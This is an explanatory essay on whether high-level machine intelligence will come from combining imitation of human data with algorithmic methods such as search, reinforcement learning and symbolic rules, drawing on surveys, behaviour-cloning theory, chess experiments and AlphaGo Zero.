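# Will high-level machine intelligence come from combining imitation of people with algorithmic methods?

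## What does the hypothesis say?

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means machines that can do almost all of the intellectual work that people do for a living. One hypothesis is that engineers will create it by combining imitation learning with algorithmic methods. In imitation learning, a system trains on records of what people did or wrote until it can produce the same sort of thing itself. Algorithmic methods are a mixed group that includes search, trial-and-error optimisation, formal logic and program synthesis (the automatic writing of programs that meet a given specification). These methods compute an answer using a goal or a rule rather than examples of what people did.

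The hypothesis has no standard statement. Versions of it appear in arguments about language models, game-playing programs and the older logic-based tradition in AI, and two people who both expect a combination to produce HLMI can disagree about nearly everything else. Some of the ambiguity comes from the term HLMI, and more comes from the word "algorithmic".

### What counts as HLMI

In 2021, the Modeling Transformative AI Risk project set out to map the debates over AI risk as a diagram of linked hypotheses. It defined HLMI as machines that can perform, singly or together, almost all the economically relevant information-processing tasks that humans perform, or that can learn such tasks quickly by human standards. This covers a plumber's diagnosis of a fault but not the physical repair. A collection of specialised systems would qualify, as would a system that has never seen a particular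 firm's accounts but can learn them about as fast as a new employee. The tasks include managing people, doing science and founding companies, so a single narrow system could not qualify.

Many of the best-known expert forecasts use a stricter definition of HLMI. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI venues in a series that began in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines HLMI as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider whether machines could do the work, regardless of whether employers would use them. Unlike the 2021 definition, this one covers "every task" rather than "almost all", requires machines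 to be both better and cheaper than people, and is not limited to information processing. Machines that met this standard would also meet the 2021 one, so HLMI in the 2021 sense comes no later and could come a good deal earlier.

Other definitions set different thresholds. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked experts about machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They wanted a new term because "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "singularity" would have tied their questionnaire to particular groups and opinions. They later regretted not specifying whether "most" meant most professions or the professions that most working people have. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, uses a more measurable definition. Machines must perform more than 90% of the tasks in O\*NET,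 an American database of occupations, better than the median person paid to do them. AGI also has many definitions, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, uses it mainly to mean human-level general capability, which is close to HLMI.

Small changes in wording can change the forecasts by decades. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about HLMI and others about the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Although the two should be nearly the same event, the combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for full automation. The researchers could not explain the gap, but one of their guesses is that people picture physical work when they think of occupations and not when they think of tasks. In the next round, which AI Impacts ran in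 December 2024 and published in September 2026, the dates were 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). That 56-year gap is a reason to check which definition of HLMI someone is using when they make a claim about how it will come.

### The ingredients, in a program that learns chess

Suppose a programmer wants a machine to play chess and has a large file of master games. The program needs a policy: a rule, nowadays usually a neural network, that gives the probability π(a | s) of each possible move a in a position s. To learn by imitation, it takes every recorded position sᵢ together with the move aᵢ that the master chose, and adjusts the network so as to make the sum

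Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

as large as possible. If masters reached some position a hundred times and moved the knight seventy times and the queen thirty times, the best fit gives the knight move a probability of 0.7 and the queen move 0.3. The network cannot simply store a table, because nearly every game soon reaches a position that is not in the file. It has to pick up regularities that carry over. Who won the games does not enter into the sum at all. If the queen move wins by force and most masters missed it, the program will mostly miss it too.

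Language models learn in the same way during pretraining, their first training stage. The position is now a stretch of text, the move is the next token (a word or part of one), and the file of games is a vast body of mostly human writing.

Search does not use the file. The program takes the current position, tries each legal move, tries each reply to it, and so on for as many steps as computing power allows. It then scores the positions at the end of each line, for instance by counting pieces, and works backwards on the assumption that each side will choose what is best for itself. It can therefore find the winning queen move even if no master ever played it. The number of lines grows very fast. If each side has about thirty legal moves, looking two moves ahead for both players means 30⁴, or 810,000, lines of play, and two more moves for each player multiply that by another 810,000. Practical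 programs therefore need some way to choose which lines to examine. One guide is a prior, the probabilities that a policy assigns before any search or reward has changed them.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the program plays whole games and learns from the results. A win earns a reward R of +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. In the simplest version, the program goes back over each game and shifts its policy in the direction that increases

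R · Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where the sum now runs over the moves that the program itself made. After a win, all of its moves in that game become a little more likely, the blunders included. After a loss, all of them become less likely. Any one game is therefore a poor teacher, but over many thousands of games the blunders turn up more often in losses and their probability falls. The program needs no human games for this. AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that reached very high strength at chess and Go, learned only by playing against itself, as Exame's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária* (2026) recounts. It does need something to tell it who won. In chess the rule for checkmate does that job. A program or procedure that decides whether an answer is correct is a verifier, and outside games good verifiers are much harder to come by.

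Finally, the programmer can write chess knowledge down. In one well-known endgame rule, a lone pawn's remaining path to promotion forms one side of an imaginary square, and the defending king catches the pawn if it can step into that square in time. A program can apply this rule to any such position without having seen an example or looking ahead. Symbolic methods all work this way, applying explicit rules to explicit symbols. Other examples are proof checkers, which test each line of a mathematical proof against the rules of logic, and constraint solvers, which look for values that satisfy a list of conditions. Such a rule is exact within its scope, and anyone can inspect it. But someone has to find it first, or write a program that can find it, and chess players have never managed to put most of what they know into such rules.

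### Why "algorithmic" is a slippery word

Imitation learning also uses an algorithm. Taken literally, the hypothesis that HLMI will combine imitation with something algorithmic is therefore uninformative, because it is true of every learning system anyone has built.

As the two sums above show, the methods can be so close that a programmer could use almost the same code for either. Both make certain moves more probable. In imitation, the moves come from people and each counts equally, while in RL they come from the program's own play and the outcome determines whether they count for or against. It is therefore useful to distinguish the methods by where the correction comes from. An imitator improves by matching a record more closely, whereas an algorithmic method in the narrower sense improves, or finds its answer, by using a goal or a rule that can show the record to be wrong.

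Even this distinction is blurry in places. When developers reward a language model for answers that human raters prefer, the procedure is RL, but the goal comes from people's judgements. The word "symbolic" is similarly confusing, because many people take it to mean "hand-written". A program that builds an explicit network of causes and effects from a large amount of data uses a statistical method to produce a symbolic result, with few rules written by people.

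"Imitation" can also mean different things. The forum post *Imitative Reinforcement Learning as an AGI Approach* proposes that agents earn reward for imitating one another, much as a baby finds it rewarding to babble back at adults long before speech is useful to it. This hypothesis also combines imitation with an algorithmic method, but the agents need not train on human text first. Someone could accept it and reject every version below.

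### Three claims under one name

According to the training version, developers will make HLMI by first training a system to imitate people and then optimising it against outcomes. This would be false if the first system to reach HLMI had learned without human examples, or from human examples alone. It would become less plausible if further RL stopped improving pretrained models on work that matters, or if developers began to drop pretraining because systems without it learned just as well. The order of the two stages is the least important part. If a laboratory mixed them from the start, the claim could be called false on a strict reading, but most of its supporters would feel that they had been right.

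According to the architecture version, HLMI will contain an explicit symbolic component, such as a logic engine or a planner, that does part of the reasoning when the machine runs. An HLMI consisting only of a neural network would refute this version.

Neither of these claims implies the other, as two kinds of chess program show. The first is a network that copies master games, then improves through self-play, and in a real game picks each move in a single pass with no look-ahead. It fits the training version of the hypothesis but has no symbolic component in play. The second is a hand-written search program that follows the exact rules of chess and uses a network, trained only to copy masters, to suggest promising moves. Its explicit search component does much of the work of choosing moves, but no part of the program was trained against outcomes.

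The architecture version is harder to test than that in real systems. A language model today usually runs inside a harness, the ordinary software that manages its memory, tools and repeated attempts. If the model writes a short program to add up some numbers and the harness runs it, an interpreter has applied explicit rules to explicit symbols. Counting that as a combination makes the claim close to trivial, since competent office workers use spreadsheets and a machine that replaced them would too. A fairer test is to remove the component that applies the rules. It was a tool if the system only becomes slower or makes more arithmetic mistakes without it, but it was doing part of the reasoning if the system can no longer work out what follows from what. This test still requires a good deal of judgement, and people who disagree about whether hybrid systems are winning often disagree about what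 to count.

The necessity claim goes further than either. In its strong form, it says that neither ingredient alone would reach HLMI, and in its weak form, that neither alone would reach it as soon as the two combined. The strong form would be false if anyone built an HLMI that had learned only by imitation, or one trained without any human data. The weak form would be false only if such a system arrived before a combined one, or at about the same time.

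Evidence for the necessity claim is much harder to find. If the first HLMI does come out of pretraining followed by RL, the training version is true, but the necessity claim may still be false, because other routes might have worked with the same funding. Developers may have used human text only because it was cheap and plentiful. The relevant evidence comes from comparing two systems that use the same amount of computing power, one of which lacks one of the ingredients. Such experiments exist for games and for some mathematical and coding tasks, but nobody can yet run one at the level of HLMI, so we have to extrapolate.

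Necessity is also different from sufficiency. A person can think that both ingredients are indispensable and that the two together still will not do.

### Where current systems stand

It is important to keep the claims apart because the evidence so far supports them to very different degrees. Developers already do what the training version describes. They pretrain today's most capable language models on enormous quantities of text and then train them further by RL, often on mathematics or programming problems where a verifier can check the answer. Recent trends also favour this version somewhat. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) summarises the 2026 report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a panel that reviews the field every five years. According to the summary, the report describes growth in data and computing power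 as running into limits, and the frontier as shifting towards reasoning and towards computation at the time of answering.

The training version is now a forecast that the present recipe will last until HLMI, which could be wrong but is no longer daring. The same facts give little direct support to the architecture version, because the core of these systems is a neural network and the explicit machinery is mostly in the harness or in the verifier that marks the training problems. Supporters of neuro-symbolic AI, the research programme that joins neural networks to explicit rules, consider that machinery more significant than their critics do. The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project's timeline model treats a statistical-symbolic hybrid as a separate route to HLMI from ordinary deep learning. The present recipe's success does not show whether combining imitation with algorithmic methods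 is necessary for HLMI.

This explains why people often talk past one another. One person may conclude that the combination has succeeded because RL is used on top of pretraining, while another concludes that it has failed because there is no logic engine, and both can be right about the facts.

### The rival views

One rival hypothesis is that imitation at scale is enough. On this view, a network must model the knowledge and reasoning behind human writing to predict it well, so a large enough imitator would reach HLMI without algorithmic methods. This view is easy to confuse with general optimism about language models. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* mentions that many researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI think such models can go a long way, but their models also go through RL, so few of them need to believe that imitation alone is enough.

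The opposite rival hypothesis is that learning from experience is enough, and that human data is unnecessary or even limits what a system can achieve. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, thinks language models are fundamentally limited because they depend on human knowledge, and he has founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue the alternative. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) puts the company's valuation at $5 billion and describes its plan as building superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. The valuation shows that investors take the idea seriously, but it is not evidence that the idea works. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of RL, holds a related view and has co-founded a laboratory for agents that learn continually from their own experience, which he discusses in Sequoia Capital's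 *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Silver's stated target is superintelligence, which is beyond HLMI, so if a combined system reached HLMI first and a system that learned only from experience later overtook it, the training version of the hypothesis would still have been correct.

Another rival view is that the two ingredients, as researchers now understand them, are not enough even together. Jerry Tworek, who helped to develop OpenAI's reasoning models and has since left to start his own company, thinks continual learning is a missing piece, because people keep learning as they work, while a model largely stops learning after training. This objection bears on the part of the 2021 definition that lets a machine qualify by learning new tasks quickly. If Tworek is right, the combination is not sufficient, but it may still be necessary. A system that went through pretraining,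 then RL, and then kept learning on the job would satisfy the training version of the hypothesis and also support Tworek's view.

It is hard to say how many researchers hold each view, because surveys rarely use these terms. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers what it would take to reach AGI, which it defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52.4% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were sufficient, and 26.2% thought they might be. The sample is small, and respondents decided for themselves what "current methods" covers. In the same poll, 22.3% answered that AGI already exists. That is about 23 people, compared with about 20 who thought current methods were sufficient,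 so at least a few respondents believed AGI had arrived but did not say that current methods were enough to produce it.

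## How far can a machine get by imitating people?

Engineers were applying imitation learning to self-driving vehicles in the 1980s, and the simplest method has changed little since. Researchers call it behaviour cloning. It is what the chess program did with its file of master games, choosing the policy that makes Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ), the total log-probability of the expert's recorded actions, as large as possible. For a language model in pretraining, which learns from documents made of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, the same sum becomes

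Σ log π(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

which is the quantity that developers maximise when they train a model to predict text. The people who wrote the text were trying to answer questions or sell things or win arguments. As Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, point out, the model has only one objective, which is to match the distribution of what those people produced.

### How small mistakes add up

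A cloned policy is trained only on situations that the expert got into. When it runs by itself, its own actions determine which situations it meets next. A program that has copied a careful driver has no examples of what to do with two wheels on the grass, because the careful driver never drove onto the grass.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how badly a cloned policy's errors can compound. If the policy errs with probability ε in the situations that the expert encounters, and each of the task's T steps adds at most 1 to the loss, the expected extra loss can grow as εT². This is because there are T chances to make a first mistake, and a mistake can spoil every step after it. Ross and Bagnell had proved this bound in earlier work, and for some tasks cloning does do this badly. The paper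 also cites a formula for a learner that predicts each item of a sequence from the one before, which is rather like predicting text. The formula applies to a chain of two-valued items where each should copy its predecessor and the learner gets one in a thousand wrong. If someone corrected every item before the next, the learner would make an average of 0.1 mistakes in 100 items. Running on its own output, it makes about 4.7, because one wrong item makes all the later ones wrong until a second error undoes the first.

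Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger, in which the learner acts and the expert labels every situation it reaches with the correct action. After each round, the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. If this brings the error rate down to ε in the situations the learner reaches, the bound becomes uεT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With ε = 0.001, T = 100 and u = 1, the bounds are 10 for cloning and 0.1 for DAgger. With T = 1,000 they are 1,000 and 1, and the bound for cloning is useless because the total cost over 1,000 steps cannot exceed 1,000 anyway. But u is small only if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. If one mistake can ruin the whole task, u can be as large as T, which makes the bound for DAgger no better than the one for cloning.

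This looks like a serious problem for reaching HLMI by imitation alone. Most jobs involve long chains of dependent steps, and the people who wrote the web text that a model imitates cannot correct the model while it is writing.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reply that the usual analysis is too pessimistic about cloning with log-probabilities, which is how developers train language models. If we add up the log-probabilities over a whole demonstration, we get the log of the probability that the imitator would have produced the entire sequence of actions. Raising that sum reduces the chance of leaving the expert's path anywhere along the way, and not only the average error per step. Suppose there are n demonstrations, a set Π of candidate policies, and a total reward between 0 and R. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation,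 the imitator's shortfall is then at most on the order of

R · log|Π| / n

The length of the task does not appear in the new bound. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R = T and the shortfall grows with T instead of T². The older bound is still correct for a given ε, but the new analysis changes how large a shortfall we should expect after a given number of demonstrations.

The result requires that one of the candidate policies match the expert exactly and that the policy use the same parameters at every step, as a language model does. If the expert's behaviour varies, growth with T² can be unavoidable when rewards accumulate step by step, unless mistakes are easy to recover from. Human writers vary a great deal, and nobody knows whether a network can represent them exactly, so the more favourable theorem does not cover pretraining on the web. In experiments with a simulated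 walker and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task. Small tests on language generation had mostly similar results, though less clear ones. Foster and colleagues still think it likely that cloning is unstable in practice and that existing theory is too coarse to explain why. Compounding error is therefore a risk for imitators on long tasks, but it won't necessarily make them fail.

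### Imitators that beat their teachers

An imitator of many experts can outperform them, even though all of these bounds measure how far an imitator falls short of the expert.

Suppose 25 chess players look at the same position, each finds the right move 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The probability that at least 13 of them are right is

Σ C(25, k) · 0.6ᵏ · 0.4²⁵⁻ᵏ, for k from 13 to 25

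or about 85%. A network that imitates all 25 players perfectly will give the right move a probability of 0.6. If it picks moves at random according to its probabilities, it is only as good as one player. If it always picks its most probable move, it plays what the majority would have played. Programmers control this with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1 the model samples from its probabilities as they stand, and as the temperature approaches 0 it picks the likeliest option almost every time.

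Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting where every expert is equally likely to have labelled any given position, an imitator at temperature 1 can never beat the best expert, because its average score equals the average of the experts' scores. At a low temperature, the imitator can beat the best expert. They tested this on chess by training three small language models, each with 50 million parameters, on games from the website Lichess written out as text. The models were given neither a board nor the rules. The first model learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, the second from players up to 1300 and the third from players up to 1500. The researchers rated each model by having it play 300 games against Stockfish, a leading chess engine, at three of its weaker settings. At a temperature near zero, the first two models reached a rating of about 1500, above every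 player whose games they had learned from, but the third did not exceed the highest rating in its training data.

Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. For the first model, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, and by more than five in some positions. This fits the common view that weak players play sensibly for a while and then blunder, each in a different way. For the third model, the researchers guess that stronger players vary less, which leaves less noise to remove, and they did find less variety in its training games. Random mistakes may roughly explain the gap between players rated 1000 and 1500, but they don't seem to explain the gap between 1500 and 2000.

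Pooling can also combine different kinds of expertise. Imagine ten specialists choosing among ten moves. Each always finds the right move in one type of position and guesses in the other nine types. In any position, the combined record gives the right move a probability of 0.19 (0.1 from the relevant specialist and 0.09 from lucky guesses by the others) and every other move 0.09. Each specialist is right 19% of the time overall, while an imitator that picks the most likely move is always right. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call the removal of errors "skill denoising" and add two other ways a model can outperform its sources, "skill selection" and "skill generalization". They tested these with simulated experts who each know part of a network of facts, and found that diversity in the data helps the model outperform them.

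This depends on people making different mistakes. Suppose our 25 players are still right 60% of the time, but in 30% of positions they all make the same mistake, and in the rest each is independently right about 86% of the time. Their majority is then right about 70% of the time instead of 85%, and adding a million more players of the same kind would not raise that figure. If each player is right only 40% of the time and the wrong ones agree on one alternative, the majority does worse than any individual. Human writing contains many shared mistakes, because people learn from the same textbooks, copy one another and have the same biases. On an open research problem, where nobody has the answer, there is no correct majority to find. Zhang and colleagues say their effect is no evidence that a model could find solutions beyond the reach of human experts.

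In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue against the hope that an AI trained to imitate people would be safe because its abilities would stop at the human level. They say developers train models on nearly everything people have written, so a model could plan using more knowledge than any one person has. It could also act faster, run specialised search programs, write its own tools, and share information among millions of copies faster than people can by talking.

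Several of these advantages don't come from imitation. A system that relies on search programs uses an algorithmic method, and Bengio and colleagues' own example of superhuman search is AlphaGo, which combined imitation with algorithmic methods. But an imitator does have the advantages of breadth, speed and copying, and they matter because HLMI in the 2021 sense does not require superhuman judgement. A set of models that each matched a competent practitioner in one occupation would be enough. Under the stricter definition that AI Impacts uses, where machines must be both better and cheaper, speed would help make them cheaper and pooling might make them better. The human ceiling is therefore a weaker objection to imitation as a route to HLMI than it first appears.

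### Chess without search

A chess program from Google DeepMind is a popular example of what a network can do without algorithmic help. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network of 270 million parameters to play without looking ahead. The network predicts the chance of winning after each legal move, and the program plays the move with the highest chance. It earned a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on Lichess. It cannot have done this by memorising positions, because most of the positions it faced were new to it.

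The evaluations used for training, however, came from search. Ruoss and colleagues took positions from 10 million human games and ran Stockfish, a search-based chess engine, for a twentieth of a second on every legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations and would have taken a single machine about 8,864 days. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team, 2024) therefore describes the work as distilling a search-based algorithm into a network.

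People can therefore cite the result for either side. It is evidence against the idea that strong play needs an explicit search component during play, and so mild evidence against the architecture version of the hypothesis. It also shows that a network can learn much of what a slow calculation produces and apply it to new cases, which makes it more plausible that a language model could learn the results of human deliberation in the same way. But no human record contains 15 billion move evaluations. An algorithm had to produce them first, so we can infer little from the result about what a network could learn from people.

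Even with this teacher, the network played worse than the version of Stockfish that had labelled its data. Against other programs on Lichess, the network was rated 2299 and that version of Stockfish 2713. The network's rating against humans was higher, at 2895. The researchers suggest several possible reasons for this gap, including that people resign lost games and that programs punish small tactical errors more reliably. The system also still used a little search. When the network rated all of its top five moves above 99%, it tended to play indecisively and fail to win games it should have won, so the researchers had Stockfish confirm the position and choose among those moves.

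GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI language model that learned mainly by predicting text written by people, scored 1755 against programs in the same study. Differences in size, data and training make this a poor comparison, but it suggests that the quality of the play a network learns from matters a great deal. In a separate test with smaller networks, Ruoss and colleagues trained one network to predict the value of every move and another to copy Stockfish's preferred move, a method called behaviour cloning. The first solved 83% of chess puzzles and the second 66%. They attribute most of the difference to the amount of data, because each position yields one preferred move but about 29 evaluated ones. Human records usually have the same limitation, because they show what an expert did but seldom how the alternatives would have turned out.

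### The case that imitation is enough

A good case for imitation alone starts from the fact that perfectly predicting human text would take more skill than writing it. A reporter can learn a trial's verdict by sitting in the courtroom, but a model that predicts the verdict from the first part of the article has to weigh the evidence. Predicting the last line of a proof, or the output printed below a program, can also be harder than writing it down. The training objective therefore doesn't limit a model to the skill of the average writer, or even of the best one.

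Text also contains traces of algorithmic methods. People write out calculations, compare plans, report failed experiments and notice their own errors. An imitator can learn these habits, including going back to fix mistakes, which it needs to do to keep errors from compounding. If the chess network could compress the results of Stockfish's search, perhaps a much larger network could compress the reasoning behind a profession's written work.

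The record of scaling gives this argument some support. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, note that GPT-4 took about ten thousand times as much computing power to train as GPT-2, which could barely write coherently. GPT-4 was also trained partly on human preferences, but that probably explains little of the difference in ability. When sceptics have named something specific that a text predictor could never learn, a larger model has often learned it soon afterwards.

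The weak point is the gap between a perfect predictor and one that people can train. A model can reduce its average error by getting better at style, common facts and routine phrasing, while still missing the few steps that decide whether a piece of work succeeds. In the chess experiments, for example, a handful of positions accounted for much of the difference in strength. Most of what people write is also a finished product. An engineer's report describes the design that worked, but often nobody records the twelve that failed or the conversation that ruled them out. Richard Sutton goes further and objects that a system that only predicts people has, in his view, no goal against which to check whether it was wrong.

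Nobody is testing whether imitation on its own is enough to reach HLMI, because developers now add RL to all of their leading models. It might be enough with unlimited data and computing power, but a forecast about HLMI depends on whether it would be enough with the data that exist.

### How much human text is left

Villalobos and colleagues, of the research institute Epoch AI, estimate the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The figure allows for differences in quality and for training on the same text several times. Their 80% interval for when developers will be using all of it is 2026 to 2032. Developers rarely publish the size of their training sets, so outsiders can't easily tell how close they are.

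The limit matters because training a larger model to imitate people takes more text. The usual rule for getting the most out of a fixed amount of computing power is to train on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The computing power needed grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of text, so under this rule ten times as much computing power calls for roughly three times as much text. On this basis, Villalobos and colleagues calculate that the stock of text would support a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ arithmetic operations, a scale they expected developers to reach in 2028. Many developers use more text than the rule recommends, because smaller models trained for longer are cheaper to run. At five times the usual ratio, the projected date was 2027.

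These dates may be wrong. In 2022 the same group put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and expected it to run out by 2024. Its estimate of the stock rose thirtyfold after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages could be better than books and papers, and that models could be trained on the same text several times without much harm. Further findings could change the estimate again. Developers can also make models larger without adding text. Villalobos and colleagues think this could be equivalent to up to a further hundredfold increase in computing power before the gains level off.

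Good text seems to be getting scarce. In July 2026 the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 reported in *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* that AI companies were buying used books in single orders of between a thousand and a million copies, presumably for the text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, is now the best-known proponent of the view that simple scaling is ending. The Korean newspaper 아시아경제 reports in *더 배울 것 없는 AI, 인간 필요 없어질까* that he argued in a keynote that developers have used up almost all the data on the internet, and that making models bigger will not be enough to reach the next level of intelligence. His view deserves attention because he helped make scaling work, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement. Even if he is right, imitation could remain the first stage of whatever comes next.

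Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to find ways around the shortage by learning from images and video, learning more from each token, or training on text that models generate. They wrote that, as of 2024, generated text had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and coding. In those fields, a program can often check answers and discard the wrong ones. 아시아경제 describes a paper in *Nature* by researchers from Oxford, Cambridge and Toronto in which models trained on other models' output without any check lost the rarer cases within a few generations and gradually began producing gibberish. If human text runs out before imitation reaches HLMI, generated text, one of the most obvious substitutes, will therefore need a verifier to decide which outputs are worth imitating.

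## How far can a machine get without human examples?

In the board game Go, a program can generate its own training data and check all of it, because the rules determine who won. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the game this way. The program began with random moves, saw no human games and became far stronger than any human player. It is still the clearest evidence that a machine can reach expert level without imitating people.

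### How AlphaGo Zero trained itself

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network. For any position, the network gives a prior probability p for each move and a value v, between −1 and 1, that estimates whether the player to move will win. Its parameters are random at first, so both outputs start as noise.

The program then plays against itself. Before each move it runs a tree search of 1,600 short simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. A simulation starts from the current position and follows one line of play until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network estimates the value of that position, and the program uses the estimate to update Q, the average value of each move along the line. To choose which move a simulation follows at each step, the program takes the one with the highest

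Q + c · p · √(ΣN) / (1 + N)

where N is the number of times the search has tried the move, ΣN is the total for all moves from that position, and c sets how much weight goes to exploring. Suppose c is 1 and the search has run 100 simulations. It has tried move A, with a prior of 0.7, 80 times and found an average value of 0.1. It has tried move B, with a prior of 0.1, only four times and found an average value of 0.3. A now scores about 0.19 and B scores 0.5, so the search tries B next. If B keeps turning out well, most of the remaining simulations will go to it.

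The share of simulations that went to each move gives a new set of probabilities, π. The program uses them to pick its move and plays on until the game ends, when the rules give a result z of +1 or −1 for each player. Training then adjusts the network to make

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

as small as possible, along with a small penalty on large parameters. The first term pulls the value towards the actual result, and the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search. If B received 75% of the simulations, the network will give B more than 0.1 the next time it sees a similar position. A better network then guides a better search, which provides better targets for the network, and the cycle repeats.

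The second term is the sum that behaviour cloning uses, so the network is still imitating an expert, but the expert is the same program made slower by search. Without the search, the network would be copying its own moves and would learn nothing from this half of the training.

### What the human games were worth

In its first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version of the original AlphaGo that trained for several months and beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0.

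Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in human expert games. This network was stronger at first, and it remained better at predicting professionals' moves and which player would win. But the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours.

That experiment compares self-play with imitation alone. AlphaGo Master, which has the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, is better evidence about the value of human games as a starting point, because it learned from them before improving by self-play. The ratings below come from a tournament in which AlphaGo Zero used a larger network that had trained for 40 days.

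| Player | Learned from human games | Searches during play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | No | Yes | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | No | No | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Zero also won a 100-game match against Master by 89 to 11. Master used some hand-made features as well as human games, so we can't say that the human games held it back. Master had already beaten leading professionals 60–0 online. Human games were therefore not necessary for superhuman Go, but a program that started from them could still reach that level.

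Search made a much larger difference than human data. Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was rated 2,130 Elo points below the full program. A gap of 200 points means that the stronger player wins about 75% of games. If the Elo formula holds for a gap of 2,130 points, the network would win about one game in 200,000. Even so, the network alone was almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015. Like the chess network that learned from Stockfish's evaluations, it had learned much of what search can find, but the best player still used explicit search.

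AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later favored some that nobody had known. But it learned "ladders", a capturing pattern that human beginners learn early, only late in training. A machine that learns without human examples may therefore acquire skills in an unexpected order.

DeepMind soon extended the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi with AlphaZero, showing that the method was not specific to Go. But each game still needed its own training run, and HLMI requires far more breadth than that.

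### Why Go was a favourable case

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of Go that they built into their program: the exact rules, a scoring method, the shape of the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position does not change its value. Human scoring is ambiguous if a game stops before the players have settled their borders, so the researchers trained the program with a stricter version that a computer can always apply.

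Few jobs provide anything close to this short list. Exact rules let the search work out the consequences of any move without error. Simulation is also very fast. If a game lasts about 200 moves, the 4.9 million games in the three-day run involved about a billion moves and more than 1.5 trillion simulations. A person playing one game an hour, day and night, would need about 560 years to play that many games. By contrast, a company that takes a month to find out whether a sales plan worked gets twelve results a year and may not know what caused any of them.

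Self-play also provides an opponent of about the right strength at every stage. Even in the first random games, one side won, so the program had something to learn from.

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two of the strongest advocates of learning from experience, accept in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that this success did not carry over from closed problems with precisely defined rewards to open-ended, real-world problems. Sutton adds in his interview with Sequoia Capital that games and formal mathematics are easier because the programmer already knows what each step does. MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, learned its own model of each game and used it to search, so Sutton goes too far when he says he thinks the field has no examples of systems that learn a model of the world and then plan with it. His co-founder Khurram Javed made the narrower claim that no system does this with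 abstractions it has discovered for itself.

### The exploration problem

A learner without human examples also has to find its first success. Suppose a language model picks each token from a list of 50,000, a problem has only one correct answer, and that answer is 20 tokens long. The model earns a reward of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for anything else. With random parameters, it gives every token about the same probability, so its chance of success on one try is

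(1 / 50,000)²⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁹⁴

Even 10⁸⁰ attempts, about one for each atom in the observable universe, would almost certainly produce no successes. The model would also learn nothing from the failures, because when the reward R is 0, R · Σ log π is also 0, and simple RL leaves the policy unchanged.

If the model already gives each correct token a probability of 0.5, its chance of getting all 20 tokens right is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. That is manageable if a program can check answers quickly. Training on each success makes the correct tokens more likely, so the next success comes sooner. At 0.9 per token, the model succeeds about once in eight tries. Developers currently get useful starting probabilities from imitation. Despite their names, DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Absolute Zero both started from pretrained language models.

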